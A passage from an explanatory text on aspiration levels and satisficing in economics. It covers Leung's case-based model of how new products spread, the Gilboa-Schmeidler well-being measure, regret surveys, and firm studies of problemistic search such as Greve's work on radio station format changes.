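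The sellers cannot both always choose low marketing. Buyers would compare every price, and competition would push prices and profits down to zero. One seller could then switch to high marketing, charge 0.6, keep every buyer who started there, and earn 0.3 on average. If both always chose high marketing, each would charge 1 and earn 0.5, but one could earn more by switching to low marketing and charging slightly less than 1. The other seller's price would then exceed the aspiration price of buyers who started there, so they would compare prices and switch to the cheaper seller.

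Papi showed that there is only one symmetric equilibrium, meaning one in which both sellers follow the same strategy and neither gains by changing it. In this equilibrium, the sellers choose their marketing and prices at random. High marketing goes with higher prices on average, since a seller gains from undercutting only if buyers compare. Papi connected this with a study by Gurun, Matvos and Seru, who found that US mortgage lenders that advertised more sold more expensive mortgages. The finding fits the model, but it doesn't show that the advertising worked by changing borrowers' aspiration levels.

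Papi's buyer looks only at the price in front of them, whereas an optimal searcher also considers the distribution of prices. As a result, buyers in the model can search more without causing sellers to change their prices or marketing. Papi offers this as one reason the internet did not eliminate price differences, even though it made searching easier.

### Satisfaction and welfare

The phone customer who gets used to paying €24 ends up as satisfied as before, although they are €4 a month worse off. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *A Cognitive Model of Individual Well-Being*, developed a measure of well-being in which such adjustment plays a central part:

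well-being = Σ wₜ (xₜ − Hₜ)

Here xₜ is the payoff from experience or fact t, wₜ is its weight, and Hₜ is the aspiration level that applies to it, which is a weighted sum of earlier payoffs. The sum can include other people's payoffs, so a colleague's higher salary can keep someone dissatisfied with their own for years. It can also include facts that serve as excuses. For example, a person who accepts that they are growing old may be less upset when they forget a name.

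Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the formula from four conditions on how a person ranks possible histories. The most distinctive one requires that, after any history, some further payoff would leave the person exactly as well off as before. That payoff is the aspiration level, the amount that would make the person content. It may differ from what they expect and from the level their choices suggest. A customer who is unhappy with the price but knows that every rival is worse will stay with the company, just as a satisfied customer would.

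We can apply the formula to the fast-adjusting phone customer, with equal weights, if we assume they stay whatever happens. A sudden rise of €4 causes shortfalls of 4, 2, 1 and so on, which add up to 8. Four monthly rises of €1 cause smaller shortfalls at first, but these also add up to 8 in the long run, so the total disappointment is the same even though the gradual rise saves the customer €6 in the first three months.

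With faster adjustment, the measure can depend almost entirely on the end of an experience. If the weights are all 1 and H always equals the previous payoff, each payoff cancels out when the next one arrives, and only the last one remains in the sum. Gilboa and Schmeidler connect this with an experiment by Kahneman and colleagues. In one trial, people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same for 60 seconds and then kept the hand in for 30 more while the water warmed to 15°C. When asked which trial to repeat, a clear majority chose the longer one, even though it contained more pain.

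Gilboa and Schmeidler warned against basing policy directly on such a measure. Taxing satisfied people to help dissatisfied ones might take money from the poor and give it to the rich, and it would give people a reason to exaggerate their aspirations. Adaptation also does not make it pointless to improve living conditions, because people do not get used to hunger. Lower aspirations make a person happier with a given payoff, but they also weaken the motive to try something better.

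However, they thought aspiration levels had some relevance to fairness. Laws that limit how much a landlord can raise a tenant's rent seem to recognize this, because they treat what the tenant has become used to as the basis of a claim.

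## Consumers deciding whether to adopt a new product

The phone customer had to switch to a rival's plan to find out what it was worth. Buyers of a new product can often read reviews or ask friends first, so one person's experiment can change what others choose. *Innovation Diffusion among Case-based Decision-makers* (Leung, 2023) models a population of such buyers using case-based decision theory, in which people judge a product by its net payoffs in similar past cases. Everyone in the model would be better off with the new product, but some people may never adopt it.

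### How people score the old product and the new one

In period 0, only the old product is on sale and everyone uses it. The new one arrives in period 1, and from then on each person chooses between the two in every period. Both products have the same price, and everyone learns everyone else's payoffs.

A person with aspiration level H gives a product the score

U = Σ (similarity between people) × (similarity between products) × (v − H)

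The sum includes every case so far, the person's own and other people's, and v is the payoff in each case. The similarity between people is 1 for the person's own cases and a number s, from 0 to 1, for everyone else's. A low s can mean that tastes differ or that people rarely hear from one another.

A case counts towards its own product with a similarity of 1. A case of the old product also counts towards the new one, with a weight s_p between 0 and 1, since someone who has used an old phone can guess some of what a new one will be like. Cases of the new product don't count towards the old one, which Leung justifies on the grounds that people know the old product well and so have less left to learn about it.

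Consumers judge other people's payoffs against their own aspiration level, H. If someone reports a payoff of 5 from the old product, a consumer with H = 2 counts the report in the product's favour, while a consumer with H = 6 counts it against the product.

In period 1, all the cases concern the old product, so the new product's score is s_p times the old one's. If a consumer finds the old product good enough, both scores are positive and the old product's is higher. Otherwise, both are negative and the new product's is higher because it is closer to zero. So the consumers who adopt in period 1 are those whose aspiration level is above the old product's payoff.

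### One ambitious buyer and four contented ones

Suppose Ruth aspires to 6 and her four neighbours aspire to 2. The old product yields 5, the similarity between people is 0.5, and the similarity of the new product to the old one is 0.6.

In period 1, Ruth has one case of her own and four from her neighbours, with a total weight of 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3. The result in each case is 1 below her aspiration level, so the old product scores −3 and the new one 0.6 × (−3) = −1.8, and she buys the new one. For each neighbour, the old product scores 3 × (5 − 2) = 9 and the new one 5.4, so the neighbours keep the old one.

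In every later period, a neighbour adds five more cases. Four come from the old product, with a total weight of 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, and raise its score by 2.5 × 3 = 7.5. They also raise the new product's score by 0.6 × 7.5 = 4.5. The fifth case is Ruth's. If the new product pays 8, her report adds 0.5 × (8 − 2) = 3, and if it pays 9, it adds 3.5. The neighbours' scores then develop as follows:

| Period | Old product | New product, if it pays 8 | New product, if it pays 9 |
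|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 12.9 | 13.4 |
| 5 | 39 | 35.4 | 37.4 |
| 8 | 61.5 | 57.9 | 61.4 |
| 9 | 69 | 65.4 | 69.4 |

If the new product yields 8, both scores rise by 7.5 per period, so the new product stays 3.6 behind and the neighbours never adopt it. If it yields 9, the gap shrinks by 0.5 per period and the neighbours adopt it in period 9.

Ruth's presence leads her neighbours to give up a product that has always satisfied them. On their own, they would never have tried the new one, however good it was. Neither a win-stay lose-shift agent nor the phone customer could switch this way, since both leave only when dissatisfied. Leung calls this effect a spillover and compares it with the early days of Reddit, when the founders created fake accounts and posts to make the site look busy.

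### Why adoption spreads downwards and doesn't reverse

In each period, consumers with an aspiration level above a certain threshold use the new product, and everyone else uses the old one. With a payoff of 9 in Ruth's neighbourhood, the threshold starts at 5, the payoff of the old product. It falls to 3.8 in period 2, 3.2 in period 3 and 2.5 in period 5, and it drops below 2 in period 9, when the neighbours switch. Someone with an aspiration level of 3 would have switched in period 4.

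The threshold falls because reviews of the new product matter more to people who are barely satisfied with the old one. When H = 4, a payoff of 9 exceeds the aspiration level by five times as much as a payoff of 5 does. When H = 2, the ratio is only 7 to 3. Leung maps this order onto the categories popularized by Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations*, from innovators and early adopters to the late majority and laggards. In the model, laggards differ from innovators only in having lower aspiration levels.

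Leung proved that nobody goes back to the old product if the new one is better for everyone and also meets the highest aspiration level. A person who has just adopted the new product ranked it below the old one a period ago and now ranks it above, so the latest round of results must have helped the new product more. In the next round, at least as many people use the new product and no more people use the old one, so the results again help the new product more. The same reasoning applies in every later round.

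So if people do switch back, the new product must be worse for some of them, or at least not good enough for the most ambitious. Leung therefore suggests using the rate of switching back as a sign of quality, and gives the example of Google+, a social network that launched in 2011, saw user engagement collapse, and closed in 2019. Google+ is an awkward example because a social network's value depends on how many friends use it, whereas payoffs in the model don't depend on the number of users.

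A low rate of switching back does not prove that a product is good. Suppose the new product pays Ruth 9 but will pay each neighbour only 3. The neighbours still adopt it in period 9, because Ruth's reports are their only information about it. They then get 3 instead of the 5 they got from the old product, but 3 is above their aspiration level, so each purchase raises the new product's score and they never stop buying it. Ruth's aspiration level is well above 3, and by period 20 her neighbours' reports have outweighed her own good experience. She goes back to the old product, which pays her 5 instead of 9. The similarity weight that let the neighbours learn from Ruth does harm here because it doesn't reflect the difference in their tastes.

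### When adoption stops early

Consider a person whose aspiration level H is below the old product's payoff v_L. Suppose that the F people with higher aspirations already use the new product, with an average payoff of v̄, and that the other N − F people still use the old one. The new product gains ground with this person in every further period if

sF(v̄ − H) > (1 − s_p) [s(N − F − 1) + 1] (v_L − H)

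The left side of the inequality is what reports of the new product add to its score. The right side is what the old product gains from continued use, minus the part of that gain that carries over to the new product. Everyone eventually adopts the new product if the inequality holds for every group that the old product satisfies. If it fails for one group, that group and everyone with lower aspirations keep the old product permanently.

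For Ruth's neighbours, the right side is 0.4 × 2.5 × 3 = 3. The left side is 3 if the new product has a payoff of 8 and 3.5 if it has a payoff of 9, which matches the table of scores. The January 2023 text prints the condition in two forms, one with v̄ − H, which Leung's proof uses, and one with v̄ − v_L. The second form would wrongly predict that the neighbours never adopt a product with a payoff of 9, because the left side would be 0.5 × (9 − 5) = 2, which is less than 3.

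The old product's head start does not appear in the inequality, so it determines when people adopt but not whether they do. The neighbours do not adopt a product with a payoff of 8 because four people use the old one in every period, and their satisfaction raises the old product's score as fast as Ruth's reports raise the new one's. The journal version, *Innovation Diffusion Among Case-Based Decision-Makers* (2025), describes this as information about the old product overwhelming information about a better one.

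At a payoff of 8, the example is exactly on the boundary, so a small change in any part of it is enough for full adoption:

| Change, with the new product still paying 8 | When the neighbours adopt |
|---|---|
| None | Never |
| They aspire to 3 instead of 2 | Period 6 |
| The similarity of the products is 0.7 instead of 0.6 | Period 5 |
| The similarity between people is 0.7 instead of 0.5 | Period 11 |
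| One of them aspires to 6, like Ruth | Period 3, for the other three |

The asymmetry between the products also makes a large difference. Reports of the old product count towards the new one with a weight of 0.6. If reports of the new product counted towards the old one with the same weight, each report from Ruth would help both products. The neighbours would then adopt the new product only if its payoff exceeded 17.

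A single free sample can also end the neighbours' lock-in. Suppose one of them receives the new product for one period and gets a payoff of 8. That neighbour's own payoff counts fully, so they prefer the new product from then on. The other three now hear from two users instead of one. The products are tied after the first round of reports and the new one is ahead after the second, so they adopt it too. In this example, the seller gains four customers by giving away one unit, but would gain no customers by only advertising Ruth's satisfaction without changing the weight the neighbours give it.

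### Radical and incremental innovations

An incremental innovation modestly improves a familiar product. A radical one offers a higher payoff but resembles the old product less, so people can learn less about it from what they already know. Leung describes a product with many features, each of which the maker can replace with a better but unfamiliar technology. Replacing more features raises the payoff and makes the product less similar to the old one.

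Suppose ten people use an old product that pays 5. Two of them aspire to 6, one to 4 and seven to 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, let everyone weigh other people's cases as fully as their own. A radical product pays 9 and has a similarity of 0.2 to the old one, and an incremental product pays 6 and has a similarity of 0.6. We can compare what happens if either of them enters the market alone:

| Aspiration level | Adoption of the radical product | Adoption of the incremental product |
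|---|---|---|
| 6 (two people) | Period 1 | Period 1 |
| 4 (one person) | Period 4 | Period 7 |
| 0 (seven people) | Never | Period 19 |

The radical product spreads faster at first and then stops at three users. The incremental one starts more slowly but reaches everyone.

The effect of a higher payoff depends on a person's aspiration level, while similarity affects everyone equally. For the person with H = 4, replacing a payoff of 6 with one of 9 raises the net payoff from 2 to 5, so each report is worth 2.5 times as much. For the people with H = 0, the net payoff rises from 6 to 9, so each report is worth only 1.5 times as much. At a similarity of 0.2, each case of the old product increases that product's lead by 80 per cent of the case's net payoff. At 0.6, the increase is 40 per cent, so the incremental product has to make up half as much. The higher payoff therefore outweighs this twofold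 advantage for the person with H = 4, but not for the people with H = 0.

Leung proved a general version of this result for products that give every consumer the same payoff. If the product with the higher payoff and lower similarity is ahead after the first reviews, it may stay ahead or be overtaken by the more familiar product. If the more familiar product is ahead then, it stays ahead. *Innovation Diffusion Among Case-Based Decision-Makers* extends the contrast to products that rely on research and development, which start fast, and products that rely on marketing, which speed up later.

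In many models of contagion, people adopt a product once enough of their neighbours have done so. More early users then make the product spread faster later, so there is no trade-off between a quick start and later momentum. Leung cites a 2019 study by Ching Jin and colleagues of products that replace one another as evidence that some innovations start fast and then slow down. That pattern is consistent with Leung's model, but many other things could produce it, such as a small pool of interested buyers. A sharper test would measure aspiration levels separately and check whether the people who hold out are the easiest to satisfy.

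The number of users is also a poor guide to welfare. In the example, the radical product eventually gives three people a payoff of 9 and leaves the other seven at 5, for an average of 6.2. The incremental product eventually gives all ten 6. A seller who is paid per user and can wait until period 19 would prefer to launch the incremental product, but buyers' total payoff is higher with the radical one, both early on and in the long run.

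### Whose reviews people read

In the model so far, everyone gives the same weight to everyone else's experience. People often listen more to those who resemble them, a tendency sociologists call homophily. Leung modelled this by raising the similarity between people with the same aspiration level, and found that homophily slows adoption when all groups are the same size.

People in the same group adopt at the same time, so if one person still uses the old product, everyone in their group does. If they give more weight to one another's cases, they therefore give more weight to experience with the old product. Suppose a new product has a payoff of 9. Ruth's neighbours adopt it in period 9 if they give a weight of 0.5 to her cases and to one another's. If they raise the weight on one another's cases to 0.6 but keep hers at 0.5, they adopt it in period 30, and if they raise it to 0.7, they never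 adopt it.

Strengthening every tie in the same proportion has the opposite effect, even though people then also pay more attention to those who still use the old product. A person's own cases keep a weight of 1, so stronger ties make them relatively less important, and for someone who hasn't adopted yet, all of those cases concern the old product. In a model where people adopt once a fixed proportion of their neighbours has done so, strengthening all ties equally would change nothing.

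Adoption also speeds up if people give more weight to early adopters. If the neighbours weigh Ruth's reports at 0.6 instead of 0.5, they adopt even the product with a payoff of 8, and do so in period 8. Leung suggests that online shops can do this by highlighting reviews from customers who often try new things, and mentions the badges that Amazon gave its top reviewers. The advice depends on the assumption that the new product is better for everyone. If tastes differ, promoting Ruth's reviews makes her neighbours buy the product sooner even though its payoff to them is 3.

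### Why Bayesian adopters do better

Leung contrasts these results with models in which people start with beliefs about the new product and update them by Bayes' rule. In the Bayesian models that the paper cites, everyone eventually learns that the new product is better and adopts it.

Suppose Ruth's neighbours know the old product gives a payoff of 5 and expect the new one to give 4. They hold this belief as firmly as if they had read three reviews reporting a payoff of 4. Ruth then reports a payoff of 8 in every period. After two reports, their estimate is (3 × 4 + 2 × 8)/5 = 5.6, and they switch. If they held their belief as firmly as if they had read a hundred such reviews, they would switch after 34 reports.

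The Bayesian and case-based models differ mainly in how consumers treat repeated reports. A Bayesian who knows that the old product gives a payoff of 5 learns nothing from another report of 5. In the case-based model, every such report adds to the old product's score, so four satisfied users of the old product can permanently outweigh one delighted user of the new one. Gilboa and Schmeidler defend the sum U on the grounds that memory can change what a person wants. That defence is weaker here because much of the old product's score comes from other people's purchases rather than the consumer's own habit.

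Replacing the sum with Gilboa and Schmeidler's average V would create a different problem. In period 1, the new product's average would come only from cases of the old product, so both products would have the same score for everyone, including Ruth. Because the model resolves ties in favor of the old product, nobody would ever try the new one. If someone did try it once, everyone else would switch in the next period. The sum makes contented people too slow to follow Ruth, but it also gives her a reason to switch first. Leung reports that the trade-off between radical and incremental products disappears in a version that uses averages. The formula printed for that version may contain a misprint, because it divides both products' scores by the same number, which would leave every choice unchanged.

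Incomplete adoption also depends on aspiration levels never changing. Suppose everyone in the neighbourhood follows the realistic rule and moves their aspiration level H halfway towards the best average payoff in all the cases they know, including other people's. Ruth's first report of 8 would raise her neighbours' aspiration level above 5, so the old product would no longer be good enough and they would adopt the new one in period 2. A lone gambler following the same rule could stay locked in, but here one person's experiment can raise everyone's aspirations because people also adjust to what others receive.

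Bayesian learning also makes demanding assumptions. To learn properly from a friend's choice, a buyer must judge how similar the friend's tastes are to the buyer's own, what the friend already knew, and whom the friend learned it from. Leung considers this unrealistic for new products in a large and varied population. A case-based buyer needs only the reports, the similarity weights and an aspiration level.

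Bayesian updating does not guarantee adoption either. If everyone expects a payoff of 4 from the new product and cares only about the next payoff, nobody tries it and there is nothing to update on. Abhijit Banerjee showed in 1992 that rational people who see others' choices but not the results can all copy one another into choosing the worse option. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn found in *Learning Dynamics in Social Networks* (2020) that Bayesian adopters learn less, and are worse off, in networks with clusters than in tree-like networks where information flows one way. Closely knit groups can therefore hold back learning in both kinds of model. In Leung's model, they do so by multiplying reports of the old product, even though every report is accurate.

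### Switching costs and changing conditions

In Leung's model, buyers can switch products at no cost, and their payoffs stay the same from one period to the next. Neither assumption suits a new communications network. Jin, Kesidis and Jang studied how users adopt such a network in *Diffusion dynamics of network technologies with bounded rational users* (2013), prompted by proposals for new network architectures to complement the present Internet. They built two models, with different kinds of aspiration level, in which users look for a satisfying technology instead of the best one. They examined how adoption depends on the cost of switching, the benefits of the old and new technologies, and the users' initial aspiration level.

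The initial aspiration level might matter more for a network than for a phone, because a network's payoff depends on how many people use it. Suppose an established network gives each user a payoff of 5, while a new one gives 2 to its first few users and 8 once half the population has joined. If only a few people aspire to 6, they switch, get 2 and go back. If more than half do, they switch together and get 8, which satisfies them. A switching cost makes the old network more likely to persist, because its users may tolerate a payoff slightly below their aspiration level. An aspiration level that falls quickly has the same effect, because users may become content with the old network before enough others are ready to leave.

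In other settings, the old choice gets worse. A farmer may have decades of experience with one kind of seed, but that experience becomes less relevant as the climate changes. In *Technology Adoption and Adaptation to Climate Change*, Eichberger and Guerdjikova (2012) studied this problem with a case-based model that includes ambiguity (uncertainty about the probabilities themselves), optimism, and pessimism.

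A simple model of these attitudes has the farmer weigh the best and worst outcomes consistent with the evidence. Suppose the usual seed yields 5 and a drought-resistant one might yield anything from 2 to 9. An optimist who puts 70 per cent of the weight on the best outcome values the new seed at 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9 and plants it. A pessimist who puts 70 per cent on the worst outcome values it at 4.1 and keeps the usual seed. The pessimist can then learn from the optimist's harvests, as Ruth's neighbours could from her reports. But Ruth went first because she was unhappy with the old product, whereas an optimist might try the new seed even when the old one was good enough.

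### Satisfied people who still want to switch

Leung's neighbours leave a product that satisfies them once another looks better. Survey evidence suggests that real users can feel the same way. In *Satisfaction to Stay, Regret to Switch*, Zou, Sun and Fang asked whether satisfaction and regret have different effects on people's plans to keep or replace a technology. Satisfaction depends on how the chosen product performs relative to the user's expectations, while regret depends on how it compares with the products the user considered and turned down.

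Zou and colleagues analysed answers from 175 students and 181 buyers in two surveys. In the first, students at an Asian university chose between two free systems for building a wiki, PBworks and Google Sites, and used their choice for an assignment. Before choosing, they saw information about how many people had already adopted each system, and some also saw who those adopters were. Four weeks later, they answered questions about their satisfaction, regret and intentions to stay or switch. The second survey questioned people in the UK who planned to buy their first smartwatch or fitness tracker with their own money, then questioned them again after three months.

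Without regret in the analysis, more satisfied users had weaker intentions to switch. The coefficients were −0.24 for the students and −0.45 for the buyers, on a scale where −1 or 1 would be a very strong link. With regret included, they shrank to −0.01 and −0.05, which could easily be due to chance. Users who felt more regret had stronger intentions to switch, with coefficients of 0.52 and 0.57. Adding regret raised the share of variation in switching intentions that the model explained from 13 to 33 per cent among the students, and from 27 to 43 per cent among the buyers.

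Satisfaction remained important for the intention to stay. Adding it to the analysis raised the share of variation explained from 22 to 34 per cent among the students and from 35 to 44 per cent among the buyers. Zou and colleagues also found a group of users who felt a lot of regret and strongly intended to switch, even though they were highly satisfied.

These users are hard to explain with a switching rule that compares the latest payoff with a single aspiration level, because that comparison alone decides whether the agent stays or leaves. Case-based scores fit them more easily, since two products can both be good enough while one still scores higher. A defender of the simpler rule could reply that people have two thresholds, one for being content with a product and a higher one that includes what they believe they gave up.

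The surveys measured people's intentions but did not track whether they switched. People reported their regret and intentions in the same questionnaire, so the results cannot show that one caused the other. The two measures may also overlap. Zou and colleagues count the wish for a second chance to undo the decision as part of regret, and someone with that wish is already close to wanting to switch. Zou and colleagues argue that the wish and the intention are distinct, since a person could act on the wish by giving up the technology altogether.

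The surveys also offer evidence on how popularity affects aspirations, which Leung's model leaves out. Zou and colleagues expected that people who follow the crowd would form high hopes and then feel let down. As predicted, students who had relied more on others' choices found that the system compared less well with their expectations, and they regretted their choice more. But buyers who had followed others tended to find that the product exceeded their expectations, and herding had no significant direct link with regret among the buyers. Many of them had also asked friends and family or searched for more information, which may have made their expectations more realistic or the decision easier to justify.

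## Firms deciding whether to keep or replace a technology

Zou and colleagues could ask people how satisfied they were with a technology, but researchers who study firms usually see only what a firm earned and whether it changed its methods. They therefore have to estimate the firm's aspiration level from its past results. They usually start from *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), in which the economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March argued that firms look for new methods when their results fall short of their aspirations.

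### Problemistic search

In Cyert and March's account of problemistic search, a firm has an aspiration level for each of its goals, such as profit, sales or market share. The firm keeps its methods while performance reaches that level. When performance falls short, managers look for a remedy, usually close to where the problem appeared. They take the first one they expect to restore performance to the aspiration level, and look further afield if they find none. A satisfied firm can therefore go years without considering a better machine that is already on sale.

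The aspiration level comes from two sources. The historical aspiration A is a weighted average of the firm's own past results, and the social aspiration B is the average result of k comparable firms:

A(t) = αA(t − 1) + (1 − α)P(t − 1)

B(t) = [P₁(t − 1) + … + Pₖ(t − 1)] / k

P is performance. The first formula is the reinforcement learner's adjustment rule, but papers on firms often use α for the weight on the latest result instead.

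The two aspirations can lead to opposite decisions about an ageing technology. Suppose a paper mill has long earned a profit of 10 a year. Its machine then begins to wear out, and profit drops by 1 every year. Its competitors still earn 10 on average, and α is 0.5.

| Year | Profit | Historical aspiration | Shortfall against own past | Shortfall against competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
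| 2 | 8 | 9.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 8.75 | 1.75 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 7.88 | 1.88 | 4 |

Managers who tolerate a shortfall of up to 2 never replace the machine if they compare the mill's results only with its own past, just as the fast-adjusting phone customer never leaves if the price rises by €1 every month. If they compare the mill's results with those of its competitors, they start searching in year 3. But if all the competitors' machines wear out at the same rate, every mill falls only 1 short of last year's industry average, and none of the managers search.

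### Which comparison serves a firm best

Dong (2021), in *Technological choices under uncertainty*, used a simulation to compare internal and external goals for firms deciding whether to keep a technology or search for another. The firms don't know what a search will find, their technologies deteriorate, and the market can change. Firms did best with an external goal based on a reasonable reference group, either firms with similar performance or the whole industry. Relying only on an internal goal could do more harm than good, and combining the two could also be worse than using a well-chosen external goal.

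Aiming for the level of the best firm in the industry was not a good policy either. The paper mill example may show why. If the best competitor earns 15 a year, a mill earning 10 with a sound machine falls 5 short every year and keeps looking for a replacement. It never settles on a machine if none on the market reliably yields 15.

Dong found that a suitable external goal helped more when technologies changed rapidly and less when unpredictable shocks shifted customers' preferences. This is plausibly because firms can learn from competitors' results that a better technology has appeared, but after a shock to demand, competitors' latest results are a poor guide to what will sell next.

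A firm that looks only at its own past can also protect itself by adjusting its aspiration level more slowly. In the mill example, the shortfall approaches 1/(1 − α) times the yearly decline. With α at 0.9, it would approach 10 instead of 2, and it exceeds the managers' tolerance in year 3. In *Sticky aspirations*, Greve (2002) found in another simulation that slow adjustment led to higher performance at every level of uncertainty examined. When the simulation replaced poor performers with copies of the best type, slow adjusters took over the population, and they did so faster under stronger selection.

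Firms need not all set their aspirations by the same formula. Luo and Shinkle (2024), in *Environmental Context and Organizational Aspiration Determination*, studied listed US firms from 2006 to 2016. They modelled a firm's aspiration as depending on its previous aspiration, its past performance and its peers' performance, and examined how the firm's attention to each depends on its environment, including the environment's complexity and how much it changes. If attention differs in this way, a researcher who applies one formula to every firm will misjudge when some of them are dissatisfied.

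A whole industry can also share a target. Moore's law is the forecast that chips' processing capability will double about every 18 months. Windrum (2004), in *Neo-Schumpeterian Simulation Models*, describes the explanation that this forecast comes true because each chipmaker fears its rivals will achieve the next doubling and spends enough on research to keep up.

### Satisficing firms in a competitive industry

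Economists have long defended the assumption of profit maximization with an "as if" argument. Firms may not calculate the best choice, but competition removes those that choose badly, so the survivors behave as if they had maximized. *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* (Winter, 1971) examines this argument with a formal model of selection among firms' decision rules and compares the result with the orthodox theory of a competitive industry.

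An example shows how selection can work on satisficing firms. Suppose there are three ways to make cloth, which cost 8, 7 and 6 a metre. Cloth sells for 9, and a firm is satisfied unless it makes a loss. At first every firm makes a profit, so none searches for another method. The firms with a cost of 6 earn the most and expand, which brings the price down. At a price of 7.50, the firms with a cost of 8 are losing money and begin to search. As the price approaches 6, every other firm must either find the cheapest method or close. Competition lowers payoffs until only the best method is satisfactory, even though no firm looked for the best method or changed its aspiration level.

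The argument fails if no firm starts with the cheapest method and no searching firm finds it. The price then falls to 7 and stays there. Every surviving firm breaks even and is satisfied, so none looks for a cheaper method. This changes only if at least one firm tries new methods without being forced to, much as Gilboa and Schmeidler's gambler needs an occasional ambitious period.

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter turned problemistic search into a model of economic growth. Nelson, Winter and Schuette (1976), in *Technical Change in an Evolutionary Model*, published an early version, and the best-known one is in Nelson and Winter's 1982 book. Each firm uses one production technique at a time. Firms with profits above a threshold keep their technique, and only those below it search. They search in one of two ways, which Windrum describes:

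1. In local search, the firm looks for a technique that nobody has used yet. The chance of finding a particular technique declines with its distance from the firm's present one, so most discoveries are small changes.
2. In imitation, the firm copies a technique already in use. The chance of copying a technique is proportional to its share of the industry's output.

If one technique accounts for 60 per cent of output and another for 10 per cent, an imitator is six times as likely to copy the first, even if the second is better. Efficient techniques still tend to spread, because the firms that use them can charge less and grow. Their growth can push a less efficient firm's profit below the threshold, so that firm may have to search even though its own technique has not deteriorated.

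Nelson and Winter wanted to improve on Robert Solow's growth model, which does not explain how individual firms find new techniques. According to Windrum, their simulations reproduced the broad course of output, capital, labour and wages in the first half of the twentieth century. They also linked firms' success at innovating to features that Solow's model leaves out, such as differences in firm size and changes in market share over time.

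Nelson and Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) used related simulations to study whether innovation leads to monopoly. Simulated industries with rapid technical change tended to become more concentrated than those with slow change. Concentration grew less when firms put their effort into imitating rather than innovating, presumably because a leader could not keep its advantage for long.

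The growth simulations show that an economy of satisficing firms could have produced the historical record. Models with maximizing firms can match many of the same totals, so the simulations cannot establish that real firms satisfice. Researchers have to look at when individual firms change what they do to distinguish satisficing from maximizing.

### When radio stations change their format

A radio station's format is the kind of programme it broadcasts, such as country music or news. Changing it is more like replacing a whole way of working than buying a machine, and the station can't be sure that new listeners will replace those it loses. According to INSEAD's *Performance is Not a Predictor of Change* (2020), Henrich Greve had collected data on stations' market shares and format changes for a dissertation on another subject. In 1993, he noticed that he could use the data to test Cyert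 and March's theory.

Greve's *Performance, Aspirations, and Risky Organizational Change* (1998) analyses 16,294 observations. For each one, he calculated how far the station's performance was above or below its historical and social aspirations. He predicted that stations would be less likely to change format as performance improved, and that this effect would be stronger above the aspiration level than below it.

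Greve used a logit model, which relates these distances to the logarithm of the odds of a format change. Sakhartov and Folta (2013), in *Rationalizing Organizational Change*, reprint the estimated slopes:

| Comparison | Slope above the aspiration | Slope below the aspiration |
|---|---|---|
| With the station's own past | −0.168 | −0.054 |
| With other stations | −0.187 | −0.048 |

One more point of performance cuts the odds of a change by about 15 per cent when performance is above the historical aspiration, but by only about 5 per cent when it is below. The figures for the social aspiration are similar, so the results support both predictions.

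Given these slopes, if a station has a 10 per cent chance of changing format when its performance equals both aspirations, it would have a 3.7 per cent chance at three points above both and a 13.1 per cent chance at three points below both. Disappointment makes a change more likely, but even a clearly dissatisfied station would usually keep its format, so real firms seem to have much more inertia than a win-stay lose-shift agent.

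The slope above the aspiration level is a problem for a strict version of satisficing. Simon's house seller gives every satisfactory offer the same value. By the same reasoning, a station three points above its aspiration level should be just as likely to change as one that is one point above, and the probability of change should jump at the aspiration level. Greve's model allows the slope to change there but does not allow a jump, so its estimates could not have shown one. Errors in measuring aspirations could also make a jump look like a slope. If the estimate is off by two points, some stations that appear satisfied are in fact disappointed.

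Researchers have offered two explanations for the weak response below the aspiration level. Managers who are far below their target may worry about the firm's survival and avoid risky changes. They may also protect their self-image by picking a more flattering comparison, such as a weaker competitor or a different goal, and so conclude that nothing is wrong.

The evidence from other industries is mixed. In *Low Performance, Firm Size, and Factory Expansion in the Shipbuilding Industry*, Audia and Greve (2006) noted that evidence of risk-taking below the aspiration level was relatively rare. Most studies had fitted a single slope to the whole range of performance, which mixes the responses of satisfied and dissatisfied firms. Sakhartov and Folta cite a study by Iyer and Miller (2008) in which firms became less likely to acquire others as their performance fell further below their aspirations,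 the opposite of what problemistic search predicts.

Romeo and Dick (2005), in *The Effect of Format Changes and Ownership Consolidation on Radio Station Outcomes*, found that changing format frequently improved a station's results. The gains varied widely between formats and became less likely as more stations adopted the new format. The change may not have caused all of the improvement, since stations tend to switch after unusually bad periods and would often have recovered anyway.

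Economists can explain the same decisions without aspiration levels. *Dynamic Product Repositioning in Differentiated Product Markets* (Sweeting, 2007) models format changes as strategic moves by competing stations and estimates their cost. Stations may have spent as much as $6 billion on repositioning in markets with revenues of about $88 billion. When switching is this expensive, a station that maximizes profit would also keep a successful format and consider replacing a failing one.

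### Maximizers that look like satisficers

Sakhartov and Folta made this objection precise. Suppose a firm always chooses the method with the higher expected profit, and forms its expectations by averaging past results. It has earned 10 in each of the past three years and expects another method to yield 9. If it then earns 4 in the next year, its average drops to 8.5 and it switches to the other method.

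Suppose a firm has no aspiration level and chooses the method it expects to pay more. After a bad year in which it earns only 4, its present method looks worse than the alternative, so it switches. A researcher who calculates an aspiration level of 10 from the firm's past performance would see that it earned less than this and wrongly conclude that dissatisfaction caused the change. Comparisons with peers can mislead in the same way, because high profits at other firms are evidence that other methods pay more.

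To find out how easily this happens, Sakhartov and Folta simulated 100 maximizing firms over 30 periods and ran the simulation 200 times, producing 600,000 observations. The firms choose among five strategies. Each strategy brings in a total income that varies at random, and the firms that choose it share that income equally. Each firm makes its first choice at random. After that, it uses past incomes to estimate the probabilities of different results from each strategy and chooses the one with the highest expected utility, given a small switching cost and its own attitude to risk.

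Sakhartov and Folta then calculated "aspirations" for these firms with the usual formulas and fitted Greve's model. The firms appeared to satisfice. Performance above either aspiration made a change less likely, and the slope for each was steeper above the aspiration than below it.

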